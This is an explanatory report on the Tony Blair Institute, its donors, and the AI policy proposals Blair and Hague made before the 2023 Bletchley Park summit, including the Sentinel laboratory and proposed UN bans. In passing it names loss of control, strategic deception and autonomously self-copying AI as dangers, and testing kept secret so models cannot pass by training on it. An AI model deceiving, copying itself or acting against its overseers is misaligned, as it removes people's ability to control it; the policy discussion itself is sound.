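# The Tony Blair Institute and the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of 2023

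## Who was speaking, and what was the summit for?

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in southern England where Allied codebreakers worked on German ciphers during the Second World War. It was the first international summit of governments on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Ministers, academics and civil society representatives attended, as did executives of the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

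Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, had spent much of 2023 urging Britain to lead the world in making advanced AI safe. He worked through the organisation he founded, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), and with William Hague, who had led the Conservative opposition against him from 1997 to 2001. Whether the summit resembled their advice and whether it was influenced by it are separate questions, and answering either requires knowing what TBI is and what the government wanted from the meeting.

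### The institute

TBI is a not-for-profit company that advises political leaders. Blair created it around 2017 by merging several charities with his consultancy, Tony Blair Associates, as McTague (2023) recounts in a profile for the magazine UnHerd. Its policy unit writes papers meant to shift public debate, in Britain and elsewhere. Most of the organisation works directly with governments, often through teams inside a president's or prime minister's office that help choose priorities and carry them out. In Nigeria, a TBI adviser worked on a programme to bring solar electricity to 25 million people. One person who knew the institute well described it to McTague as a "McKinsey for world leaders", after the management consultancy.

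TBI was growing fast in the year of the summit. It had 874 employees at the end of 2023 and an average of 719 over the year, up from 514 in 2022, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024). It reported more than 150 current or recent projects in 36 countries. Its income for the year was $145.3 million, and it spent rather more than that. By comparison, Policy Exchange, a prominent British think tank, had an income of £4.3 million in 2023–24.

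Blair is the executive chairman of the Tony Blair Institute and takes no salary. He is also the company's only member, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025), so nobody else can vote as a member.

### Who paid for it

TBI has said publicly that donations and business partnerships let it do most of its consultancy at no cost to governments. McTague found that "government advisory work" brought in $79.4 million of the institute's $81 million turnover in 2021. The two statements are consistent if the $79.4 million includes donations, recorded under the work they fund, and not only fees from governments.

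The largest donor that reporters have identified is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company. His personal foundation gave TBI $10 million in 2019, by McTague's account, and the figure had risen to $33 million by 2021, with another $49 million planned. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, a New Statesman investigation (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025), puts the foundation's gifts and pledges since 2021 at £257 million or more, but much of that came after 2023. *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a longer version published by Agência Pública, divides the money into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and $218 million in pledges since then.

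Even the smaller sum, $130 million, is a lot for one donor. UnHerd (2023) put TBI's turnover at $81.3 million in 2021 and $121.3 million in 2022. Adding the 2023 figure gives about $348 million over three years. If TBI booked all of the $130 million as income over those years, Ellison's foundation supplied a little over a third of the total. UnHerd also listed Bill Gates and the foundation of Anne Wojcicki, a genomics entrepreneur, as donors, and reported that three of the directors who sat on the board with Blair had links to American technology companies. One of them, Awo Ablo, was also a director of Oracle.

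Critics say this money shapes the advice. Former colleagues of Blair were already making this charge to McTague in the summer before the summit. The fullest case came two years later, when reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, the newsrooms behind Geoghegan and Bulman's article, interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously. A former senior adviser told them that on technology policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". Others described joint retreats with Oracle and advice to poorer countries that felt to them like selling. Two employees recalled that passages about risks started to disappear from their draft reports.

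TBI denies it. A spokesperson told Geoghegan and Bulman that TBI and Oracle are separate entities, that they collaborate to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that TBI does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. Benedict Macon-Cooney, the institute's chief policy strategist, said that there was no conflict of interest and that TBI reserves donations for stated purposes. The institute also says that its belief in technology led it to work with technology companies, and not the reverse, as critics claim. Blair's history gives this some support, since he wanted identity cards as prime minister, long before Ellison's large gifts, and now campaigns for digital identity, among other things.

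The dispute has continued. In December 2025 the *Summary of investigation* (2025) from Britain's Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists cleared TBI of unregistered lobbying. The finding is narrow because the law covers only messages to ministers and the most senior civil servants on behalf of a paying client. The inquiry focused on one meeting in January 2025, and the registrar relied on TBI's assurances that nobody had paid it for such work. The finding does not settle the separate complaint that donors influence what an institute argues in its own name. In September 2026 *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) reported that companies pay from $25,000 a year to join a TBI network that offers contacts at party conferences. TBI replied that it had done nothing improper and applies a rigorous independence policy to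 the network's members.

The detailed examples in the 2025 investigation concern health records, Oracle's systems and digital projects in Africa, not AI safety or the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. They are a good reason to read TBI's papers with its donors in mind, but they do not establish that a donor wrote or asked for any particular proposal about safety.

### Why Blair and Hague wrote together

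Blair and Hague explained their alliance in The Times on 22 February 2023, the day they published their first joint report. In *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, Hague and Blair (2023) compared the present change in technology to the Industrial Revolution, which politicians took decades to catch up with. They thought British politicians were repeating the mistake by fighting "at the margins of tax and spending policy". They believed that growth, equality, better schools and stronger defence would all come to little unless the country led in science and technology. Since both left and right needed this, Blair and Hague wanted the parties to share an agenda through the 2020s, and they saw it as a strength that the subject did not divide people along party lines.

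Rishi Sunak's Conservative government could adopt a plan signed by men from opposite sides without seeming to take Labour's advice, and Labour could keep it if it won the next election. The article does not spell out this advantage. The joint approach also suited Blair's politics. McTague describes an argument inside TBI from 2017 over whether "renewing the centre" meant rebuilding the centre-left alone or allying with the centre-right against populists, and people at the institute told him that Blair wanted the second.

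The partnership lasted, and William Hague's *Publications* page lists seven papers titled "A New National Purpose", on subjects from biotechnology to quantum computing. The second, from June 2023, was about AI and contains the proposals relevant to the summit.

### From a global regulator to five objectives

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, just before meeting President Biden at the White House. The UK government said that countries, technology companies and researchers would agree safety measures "to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak also wanted to persuade Biden that Britain should take a leading role, with a global AI regulator in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the jointly funded European particle-physics laboratory. Alliance News'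 *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he was due to tell the London Tech Week conference on 12 June that he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation.

By September the ambition was smaller. On the 4th the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

- a common understanding of the risks of "frontier AI" and of why they call for action;
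- a process for countries to go on working together afterwards, including support for national and international frameworks;
- measures that individual organisations ought to take to make frontier AI safer;
- subjects for joint safety research, such as how to evaluate what a model can do, and new standards;
- a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

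The list includes no regulator or shared laboratory. A week before the meeting, analysts at the foreign-policy institute Chatham House called the aims "relatively modest" in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). They expected no new regulatory framework, and thought success would mean a shared view of the main risks and a process that continued, perhaps with another country as the next host. They explained the modest aims by noting that private companies develop most AI, whereas states drove nuclear technology and space flight, and that the United States and China were competing over AI. Britain could at first do little more than bring people together and set an example.

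The objectives depend on the meaning of "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write a program and answer a chemistry question, while a narrow system does a single job. The definition compares a model with the best of its day rather than with a fixed threshold of ability or computing power, so a model can count as frontier one year and not the next without changing.

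Within that class, the government focused on two kinds of danger. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of the people trying to direct it. The government also allowed for a few narrow systems with especially dangerous abilities, but the main subject was the most powerful general models.

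### Who got in, and what the agenda left out

The government limited the meeting to around 100 participants. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a diplomat, were organising it as the prime minister's representatives. Clifford attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. The places would be split roughly equally among cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford restricted the corporate places to companies "building the most powerful models". He said the aim was to scrutinise those companies rather than to shut out their competitors. For everyone else, there were public question sessions online and four official events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British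 Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society.

The choice of subject drew more serious objections than the guest list. Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (2023), they sorted the harms of AI into accidents, misuse, supply chain harms such as poor labour conditions, and structural harms such as the concentration of economic power. Many of these were already happening. An AI system that sifts job applications can discriminate even if it is far from the frontier, because the damage depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is. Davies and Birtwistle warned that if "safety" meant only extreme risks, international governance would in practice exclude every existing system. They also thought the frontier was a poor target for rules because it keeps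 moving, there was no agreed test for it, and some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified.

The government answered that it did not mean to play down misinformation, bias, discrimination or the loss of jobs to automation. It said that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and other bodies were already dealing with these issues, and that it was handling them at home through its plans for AI regulation. The summit would fill a gap without duplicating that work.

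This is a fair reason to limit the agenda of a two-day meeting. The government narrowed only the agenda, and its definition of AI safety was about as wide as its critics wanted, covering physical, psychological and economic harms to anyone from an individual to the whole world. But the answer is only as good as the other processes it relies on, and it doesn't address the critics' more practical suggestion. Davies and Birtwistle pointed out that testing before release and clear responsibility for developers would help against both present and future harms. A summit could have pursued those measures without first deciding which harms mattered more.

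### The taskforce

In April 2023, months before the summit, the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to build up the state's own expertise in foundation models and their safety. Developers train these models on broad data and can then adapt them to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, matching the summit's agenda. Despite their doubts about the word "frontier", Davies and Birtwistle welcomed the spending because companies revealed little about their leading systems and someone outside the industry needed to be able to study them. The taskforce later became the core of the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced in the week before the summit.

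### Timeline, February to November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Blair and Hague publish their first joint report, on science and technology. |
| April | The government sets up the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit. |
| 12 June | Sunak opens London Tech Week and presents Britain as a home for AI regulation. |
| 13 June | Blair and Hague publish their joint report on AI. |
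| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. |
| 4 September | The government publishes the summit's five objectives. |
| 11–25 October | Four partner organisations hold the official preparatory events. |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute. |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration. |

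## What did Blair and Hague propose before the summit?

The first joint report, from February 2023, covered AI along with subjects ranging from pension funds to planning permission for laboratories. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) wanted the state to develop its own general-purpose AI. British firms would supply it at first, while the government built an elite public laboratory modelled on DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, and OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. They also feared a "race to the bottom" in which AI advanced faster than anyone's ability to control it. To prevent one, they proposed a British-led international research effort inspired by CERN and the International Space Station. They also proposed an informal "T3" group with the United States and the EU to agree technical standards, monitoring of the computing power used to train AI, and export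 controls against authoritarian states. The report outlined much of the June plan. The main change in June was to the public laboratory's purpose, from building AI for public services to testing and understanding the most advanced models.

Blair and Hague's second *A New National Purpose* report (2023), subtitled *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*, came out on 13 June, six days after Sunak announced the summit. It does not mention the summit, though one line praises the prime minister for starting an international conversation about regulation. Blair and Hague wrote the foreword together, according to The Guardian's *AI could be most substantial policy challenge ever, say Blair and Hague* (2023). The copy of *A New National Purpose* (2023) on Hague's website lists Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as authors. Blair and Hague put their names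 to the whole report, so the proposals can fairly be called theirs, but they did not draft them alone.

### Why they wanted a new laboratory

Blair and Hague thought that many of the leading AI companies had behaved very responsibly, but gave three reasons not to rely on companies' good behavior. Companies compete, so safety is not their priority. A company in control of very advanced AI could become more powerful than a state. And a government cannot regulate something it does not understand and cannot predict.

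The third reason, a worry about companies, was also a criticism of the British state. By their account, the government's advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute had little or nothing about large language models. Blair and Hague concluded that the people who understood the technology worked in private companies and that the state had to hire some of them.

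Blair and Hague wanted the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to give up its AI work and concentrate on "digital twins", which are computer models of physical things. Its AI funding would go to the new laboratory. They also wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, a group of outside advisers, and take more advice from leading technology companies. The council may already have closed, since a witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that it ended in May or June. Blair and Hague supported the new taskforce, but they wanted its head to report directly to the prime minister and thought £100 million was too little funding.

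### What Sentinel would do

Sentinel was the placeholder name for the laboratory. Blair and Hague gave it three objectives.

The first was to develop ways of examining advanced AI systems and interpreting what happens inside them, while working out how to regulate them. Sentinel would study how to contain a dangerous system and would design new systems that people could more easily understand and control. It would also work on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some tests existed, but nobody had settled which were right, and Sentinel would have to invent others. It would keep some tests secret, because a published test can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, which might then pass without being any safer.

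The second objective was to keep Britain and its partners close to the leading edge of AI, so that they had advice they could trust. Sentinel might, for example, assess whether superintelligent abilities were likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown. It was meant to understand frontier AI, and to advance it only if safety improved as well. This limit would be hard to keep, because the people best able to examine a frontier model are often those who could build one, and both tasks need the same chips. Blair and Hague did not say who would enforce the limit.

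The third was a wider variety of AI. Technology companies were concentrating on large language models, which sell well but which Blair and Hague thought might be vulnerable to misuse. They wanted the state to fund other kinds of AI, in the hope of finding algorithms that could match the abilities of large language models and that people could interpret.

They then set four conditions, which they called "red lines", and expected the laboratory to fail if the government broke them:

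- enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom to make deals with companies quickly;
- the same freedom of action as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder with unusual legal independence, and the ability to recruit the best technical people;
- a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a frontier company's laboratory;
- strong information security, both to stop dangerous models leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems.

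Blair and Hague did not put a price on Sentinel, but their yardstick was DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year, mostly on salaries and computing. They thought it better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter globally. They estimated that the government spent £200 million to £300 million a year on AI in total, so a laboratory on DeepMind's scale would have cost three to five times as much.

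That is in tension with their case against the Turing. They argued that a lack of money did not fully explain its record, because Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had done important work on fairly small budgets. Both claims can be true, since publishing good research is much cheaper than keeping up with models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But that difference makes Mila a weak precedent for Sentinel.

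The condition about leadership could also undermine one reason for a public laboratory, which was to give ministers advice free of conflicts of interest. A director from a frontier company might have to judge former colleagues. Blair and Hague recognised this danger elsewhere in the report, where they proposed that company experts spend a year working in government. They wanted a code of conduct, though not an onerous one, to limit regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

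### CERN, the IAEA and "regulation is research"

Blair and Hague proposed that Sentinel would "loosely resemble" a CERN for AI and would aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator that worked like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). CERN is for shared research, while the IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons.

Blair and Hague proposed that Britain start the laboratory immediately, without waiting for allies to agree, and invite them to join. Members would pay no premium, and Britain would promise not to use membership as leverage in other disputes, as the EU had done to Britain with its Horizon research programme. Sentinel would begin by promoting best practice in the top AI laboratories. Within five years it would aim to become the international regulator, in preparation for the spread of very capable models. Sentinel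 would start without the signed agreements between states that give the IAEA's inspectors their authority, so Blair and Hague were betting that its expertise would bring it authority later.

Blair and Hague put research and regulation so close together because nobody had a theory of what a given model would be able to do, and researchers kept discovering new abilities in existing models. In their words, "regulation is research; research is regulation". For example, a regulator that wants to keep out any model that could help someone make a nerve agent must first find out how to test for that ability, and the rule will work only as well as the test does.

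This is a good argument about frontier models. It applies much less to some of their other proposals, such as making companies label deepfakes, where the main problem is enforcement. It also doesn't settle who should make the decisions. In the report, Sentinel is partly an adviser, and Britain would set up a regulator alongside it in the medium term. *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a summary posted on publication day by one of the people who worked on the report, calls Sentinel both a laboratory and a regulator. The difference would matter because a laboratory that needs companies to cooperate may find it hard to punish them as well.

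### How companies would come to hand over their models

Blair and Hague suggested that frontier developers could at first make a voluntary pledge to give Sentinel the code and other details of their models for analysis. If enough countries supported the approach, sharing this information could become a legal requirement.

They suggested an incentive for companies to cooperate and two forms of pressure for the longer term. Governments could let cooperating companies train new models on public data where appropriate. International legislation could make membership of Sentinel compulsory for AI companies above a certain size. Companies could also be required to put any model above a set level of capability through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying it to the governments of participating countries.

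The last measure would have been the easiest to introduce because governments can decide what they buy, but it covered only sales to governments. A company could fail the evaluation, or skip it, and still release the same model to the public. Only the broader legal duty could have closed that gap, and Blair and Hague made it depend on international support that did not yet exist. They also did not say what Sentinel could do if it found a model dangerous, and a duty to submit models for testing would not by itself have given it the power to stop their release.

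### Principles for everyone, bans at the UN

Sentinel was one part of a wider plan for international action at three levels.

At the broadest level, Blair and Hague wanted all countries to agree on core principles, whatever the state of their diplomatic relations. The agreement would be loose and not legally binding, so that governments could build on it later. It had to include China. They reasoned that no government would want AI to create serious risks it could not control, and that the Chinese Communist Party also wanted controllable AI, though sometimes for very different reasons. Their model was the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which scientists and philosophers warned of the dangers of nuclear weapons. International leaders would sign the new statement, which would cover AI's potential as well as its dangers. Blair and Hague also suggested an early agreement among all nuclear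 powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

The next level was law. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, Britain would push for a UN framework or treaty on the most urgent safeguards. The UN secretary-general was already promoting a Global Digital Compact, but Blair and Hague thought it too broad because it also dealt with matters such as internet access. Their treaty would cover AI in research at laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Governments would also discuss which uses or abilities to ban outright everywhere. The candidates were:

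- highly capable "agentic" AI, which acts on its own instead of assisting a person;
- impersonating a specific person without permission;
- strategic deception;
- AI that can copy itself autonomously, as a computer virus does;
- using AI to create biological weapons or deploy nuclear weapons.

Blair and Hague offered the list for discussion, not as a set of demands, but agentic AI stands out on it because it is a broad way of building useful products, while the other candidates are mostly specific dangers. They wrote only that it might prove too dangerous to develop in highly capable forms. Their emphasis had changed by January 2025. In *The New AI Action Plan*, Blair and Hague (2025) quoted a forecast that AI agents could join the workforce that year, and used it to argue that Britain should move faster to seize the opportunities.

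### Between Washington and Brussels

The third level was Britain's position between the big economic blocs. The EU was preparing a single AI law covering many uses, with obligations that depended on risk. The United States and Britain left most detailed rules to the regulators of each sector. Blair and Hague thought heavy EU rules could entrench large companies and disadvantage open-source developers. They also thought the American government was too reluctant to build its own expertise. They pointed out that it had spent $1.73 billion on non-defence AI research in 2022, compared with $42 billion in today's money on NASA in one year of the space race.

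The report therefore recommended that Britain broadly follow American standards in the near term and diverge from the EU. British companies could still choose to have their models assessed against EU standards so that they could export. As its own expertise grew, Britain might move away from the American position too. The aim was a relatively lightly regulated industry with an agile regulator that understood the technology. Light regulation is compatible with UN bans if the bans are few and cover only the worst dangers, but the report has little on where light regulation should stop.

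This position was evidently politically delicate, since the two published versions of the foreword differ. In the version on TBI's website, Britain would work with the EU while developing regulation "aligned with US standards". The copy by Macon-Cooney and colleagues on Hague's site has neither phrase and refers to working with allies, though it adds "Europeans" to the countries that would help at the UN. The Independent's article on the launch, *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*, used the wording from TBI's website.

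### Ten times the chips

Blair and Hague argued that none of this would work if the state lacked the computing power to study advanced models. The government planned a national research resource with 3,000 AI accelerators, specialised chips for training and running models. Blair and Hague asked for 30,000, the number they estimated OpenAI had used to train one model.

The government also planned to have an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. Blair and Hague wanted that capacity within a year, renting it if necessary. The launch-day summary, *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, gave an earlier deadline of the end of 2023.

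Blair and Hague urged haste because, by their estimate, the computing power behind leading models was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate it would double eight times in four years, so a leading model in 2026 would use about 250 times as much as GPT-4 had in 2022. Under the existing plan, they calculated, the whole British state would have about as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4, and would have to share it among many uses. Even 30,000 accelerators would soon have looked small, and Blair and Hague asked for regular reviews of the number.

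They wanted the extra computing capacity to come with controls. Under "tiered access", researchers who asked for more of the national resource would face more outside scrutiny and have to show responsible use. The idea came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In the executive summary, the government would be "requiring" tiered access, but in the detailed recommendation, regulators would only explore it. Tiered access would also have applied only to public computing, which the companies training the most powerful models did not depend on.

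Two other measures would have affected those companies. Firms that sell very large amounts of computing for AI would have to check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Blair and Hague also wrote that laboratories should be "required or encouraged" to report training runs above a computing threshold, perhaps the amount used for GPT-4. That wording leaves open whether a company could refuse.

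### What the critics said

Blair struggled with the practical details when Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, interviewed him two days after publication. Smith (2023), in *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, asked how companies could label deepfakes when open-source tools were common and people could edit out a watermark. Blair did not know, but expected the answer to involve strong sanctions for rule-breakers. He was also unsure how to make AI tutors safe for children when chatbots invent facts. He wanted proper copyright protections, and thought the details needed serious discussion with experts. He accepted that AI decisions about public services could be biased, but wanted to go ahead because of the benefits and investigate the problems afterwards.

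The interview is fair evidence that Blair was promoting a general direction more than a finished design. It is less informative about Sentinel, because the reported questions were about other parts of the plan. The written proposal was more detailed on deepfakes than Blair's answers were. It included a technical standard for labels, hidden signals to help detection, and fines for social media platforms that failed to remove unlabelled fakes. Smith's question still applies, though, because a platform can't easily remove an unlabelled fake it doesn't recognise.

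Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, was a friendlier critic. He had reviewed the February report, appeared in the acknowledgements of the June one, and spoke on TBI's launch panel. In *AI and the Future of Britain*, his notes for the event published by Air Street Press, he agreed that the Turing had failed to deliver and that the government's computing targets were too low. He mentioned that Anthropic, the American AI company, had suggested the United States spend $4 billion over three years on a cluster of 100,000 chips. At the same rate, Blair and Hague's 30,000 chips would have cost about $1.2 billion.

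He disagreed about the risks. He argued that nobody had shown how existing systems could lead to an AI bent on destroying the world, though a vocal minority worried about extinction, and that people who wanted new policy should be able to describe the danger. He was suspicious of large companies asking for regulation, since a licensing system for models could protect them from open-source competitors. He preferred the government's existing approach of identifying specific harms and giving current regulators the power to deal with them.

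Blair and Hague had not asked for licences, although The Guardian reported that Labour's Lucy Powell was calling for them at the time. They could also answer that if nobody understood the danger well, it was sensible to set up a laboratory to study it. This is a better argument for Sentinel's research than for its powers. It is reasonable to pay scientists to investigate an uncertain risk, but forcing companies to hand over their models, or banning a type of AI, requires more evidence that the risk is real. Benaich's suspicion of industry is also relevant to the report, since Blair and Hague wanted more advice from leading technology companies and thanked three DeepMind employees for their help.

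The angriest reply came from Adrian Smith, the Turing's director. In Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, he called the comments about his institute "ill-informed" and complained that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinions. He argued that the Turing was uniquely placed to advise the government and asked for significant investment in AI research to support that work. TBI's acknowledgements only partly bear out his complaint about consultation, since they include people from Oxford, Cambridge, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several companies, but nobody whose listed affiliation is the Turing.

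Smith was defending his own institution, and later reviews found problems there. In 2024 an independent panel concluded that the Turing's governance was one of the barriers to its national role, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*. Two years later UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body, judged that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). But it also found clear evidence of scientific excellence. The funding body called for clearer focus and stronger governance in its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, and recognised the value of a strong national institute for AI.

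## What did Blair and his institute say about the summit, then and later?

Fifteen days after the June report came out, Blair discussed the summit at an event that Chatham House held with Microsoft and TBI. He spoke alongside Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords. The event's transcript, Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*, contains most of his recorded remarks about the coming summit.

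### Chatham House, 28 June 2023

Chloe Smith, then the science and technology secretary, spoke by video to open the event, which TBI had helped to organise. She said the summit would consider how countries could work together to reduce the risks of AI, including those from frontier systems. She called Blair and Hague's report "compelling" on the promise of the technology and on Britain's need to stay at the forefront. Her praise was general. She did not mention Sentinel or commit the government to any of the proposals.

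Bronwen Maddox, the director of Chatham House, asked what governments should do first. Blair thought they should start with how they organised themselves, and he repeated the report's request that the taskforce answer to the prime minister. He found the government's ambition to lead the field sensible and achievable. But he thought that even the technology's inventors were unsure where it would go next, and that Britain could not set its own rules and ignore everyone else's, so it would need close partnerships, including with the United States and the EU.

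Blair named three dangers: new bioweapons, interference in elections, and job losses, possibly as many in white-collar work as elsewhere. He expected politicians to default to regulation, because they understand it, and to find reimagining the state much harder. He described himself as "an opportunity person" who also wanted to reduce the risks.

Maddox then asked whether there should be a new agency to regulate AI, and mentioned that some people wanted an equivalent of the IAEA. Lane Fox said yes, though perhaps only for five years, until countries and departments had the skills themselves. Blair agreed, "subject to getting really good people" to run it. His one-sentence answer shows that he was open to a regulator, but it is unclear what kind, because the question did not distinguish a British agency from an international one.

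Brad Smith was more specific. He wanted governments to license companies for certain foundation models and for certain critical uses, such as controlling infrastructure. Each country would have its own licensing regime, alongside an international agency. He feared that if ten countries each demanded a different safety process, the confusion would slow innovation and cause errors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested the IAEA to him as a model for the agency, and Blair and Hague had suggested the same model in their report. Smith was coming to prefer the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency whose common safety processes let aircraft fly between 192 countries.

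The June report did not say what Sentinel could do about a model it found dangerous. Licensing would have filled that gap, because a government can refuse a licence. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer and could handle the paperwork more easily than a small competitor could, so Nathan Benaich's suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation applies here too. Smith himself did not think checking models would be enough. He compared a model to a car's engine, which has to be safe but is only part of a safe car, and said that what mattered in practice was how people used the model.

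He also said the world needed a "new paradigm" for managing the safety of AI, and that Britain could help by hosting a summit on the subject. When Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what that paradigm would be, Blair replied that they would be "lucky to get a new paradigm" from a summit that year. He hoped for "an exposing of the political class to the full magnitude of this challenge", which he would count as a good first step.

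This is the clearest statement of what Blair wanted from the summit, but it is easy to miss. Ebrahimi's news report that evening, *Governments and businesses must get to grips with AI, Tony Blair warns*, quoted Smith's call for a new paradigm but not Blair's doubt about it. Blair also hoped for far less than he had proposed in the report he had just published with Hague. The report set out a plan for Britain and its allies over several years, whereas he was now talking about a single meeting, and he did not ask it to create Sentinel or agree a treaty.

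### The July conference and the invitation to China

TBI held its annual Future of Britain conference in central London on 18 July. Blair's opening speech was mostly about using technology to rebuild the state. He said that proper use of health service data could save £10 billion a year through earlier detection of illness, and he complained that the government was not creating the digital identities that a digital state would need. He acknowledged that the dangers of the technology were "also huge", according to LBC's *Failing to master AI could see retreat of progressive politics* (2023). But his main warning was that progressive parties would retreat into old-fashioned state intervention or divisive identity politics if they failed to master the new technology.

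At the conference, Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, rather than Blair, urged Sunak to invite China to the summit, as The National reported in *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). Vallance argued that excluding people who were leading in a field was never sensible, and that China was doing important work on AI and raising legitimate questions about how to respond to it. The government had by then spoken of like-minded countries acting together, but had not confirmed whether it would invite China.

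Vallance was a guest speaker, so his view was not necessarily TBI's. It did fit the June report, but wanting China to sign a loose statement of principles is not quite the same as wanting it at a particular summit. Neither The National nor LBC quoted Blair on the guest list or anything else about the summit. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, raised a different concern about China in a video message. He did not want Europe to depend on either American or Chinese technology.

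### The official guest list

Most of the documented statements about the summit by Blair, Hague and TBI are from June and July 2023, and the absence of later ones is not evidence of what they thought of it.

TBI is not on the UK government's list of confirmed organisations, which was last updated on 31 October, the day before the summit. The list's 46 entries under academia and civil society include several organisations that Blair and Hague had discussed in June, among them the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Mila. Microsoft is also on the list, but Chatham House and Oracle, whose founder is TBI's largest known donor, are not.

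The summit had room for only about 100 participants, and the government left out many organisations that had worked on the subject, so TBI's absence from the participant list is weak evidence of how ministers regarded it. The list names organisations, not individuals, so it doesn't show whether someone connected to the institute attended in another role.

### The 2024 paper on an AI bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and the new government began drafting an AI bill. According to press reports, the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. TBI gathered people from companies, universities and civil society to respond, which led to *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), by Jakob Mökander and Marie Teo of TBI and four outside researchers, including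 Helen Margetts, the Turing's director of public policy. Relations between TBI and the Turing had evidently improved.

Mökander and his co-authors wanted a law making the AI Safety Institute an independent technical body that would improve the science of testing frontier models, promote international standards and support outside assessments of companies. They insisted that it should not become a regulator, because that would damage the trust its work with industry depended on. It could monitor companies and publish whether they complied, but existing regulators would do most of the enforcing. They thought a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary. Until then, ministers could impose penalties based on the safety institute's evidence.

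This departs from the plan for Sentinel to grow into a regulator. Blair and Hague expected in 2023 that a laboratory's expertise would bring it authority, whereas Mökander and the co-authors feared a year later that a laboratory with authority would lose the cooperation its expertise relied on. The change is smaller for Britain, since the June report also proposed a separate British regulator in the medium term.

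The separation might not work as well as they hoped. If a minister can fine a company using evidence from the AI Safety Institute, the company has a reason to be careful about what it shows the institute, even though the institute doesn't impose the fine itself.

The 2024 paper was also more cautious about new rules. Mökander and the co-authors judged that the limited risks current frontier systems posed to national security did not justify a restrictive approach. They pointed out that most AI development happens outside Britain, so measures that only delayed a model's release in Britain would do little for safety. They suggested that Britain need not repeat safety tests already done in another country that had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the declaration from the next summit, in Seoul. They also wanted British rules to be consistent with both US and EU rules, whereas the June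 report had recommended diverging from the EU.

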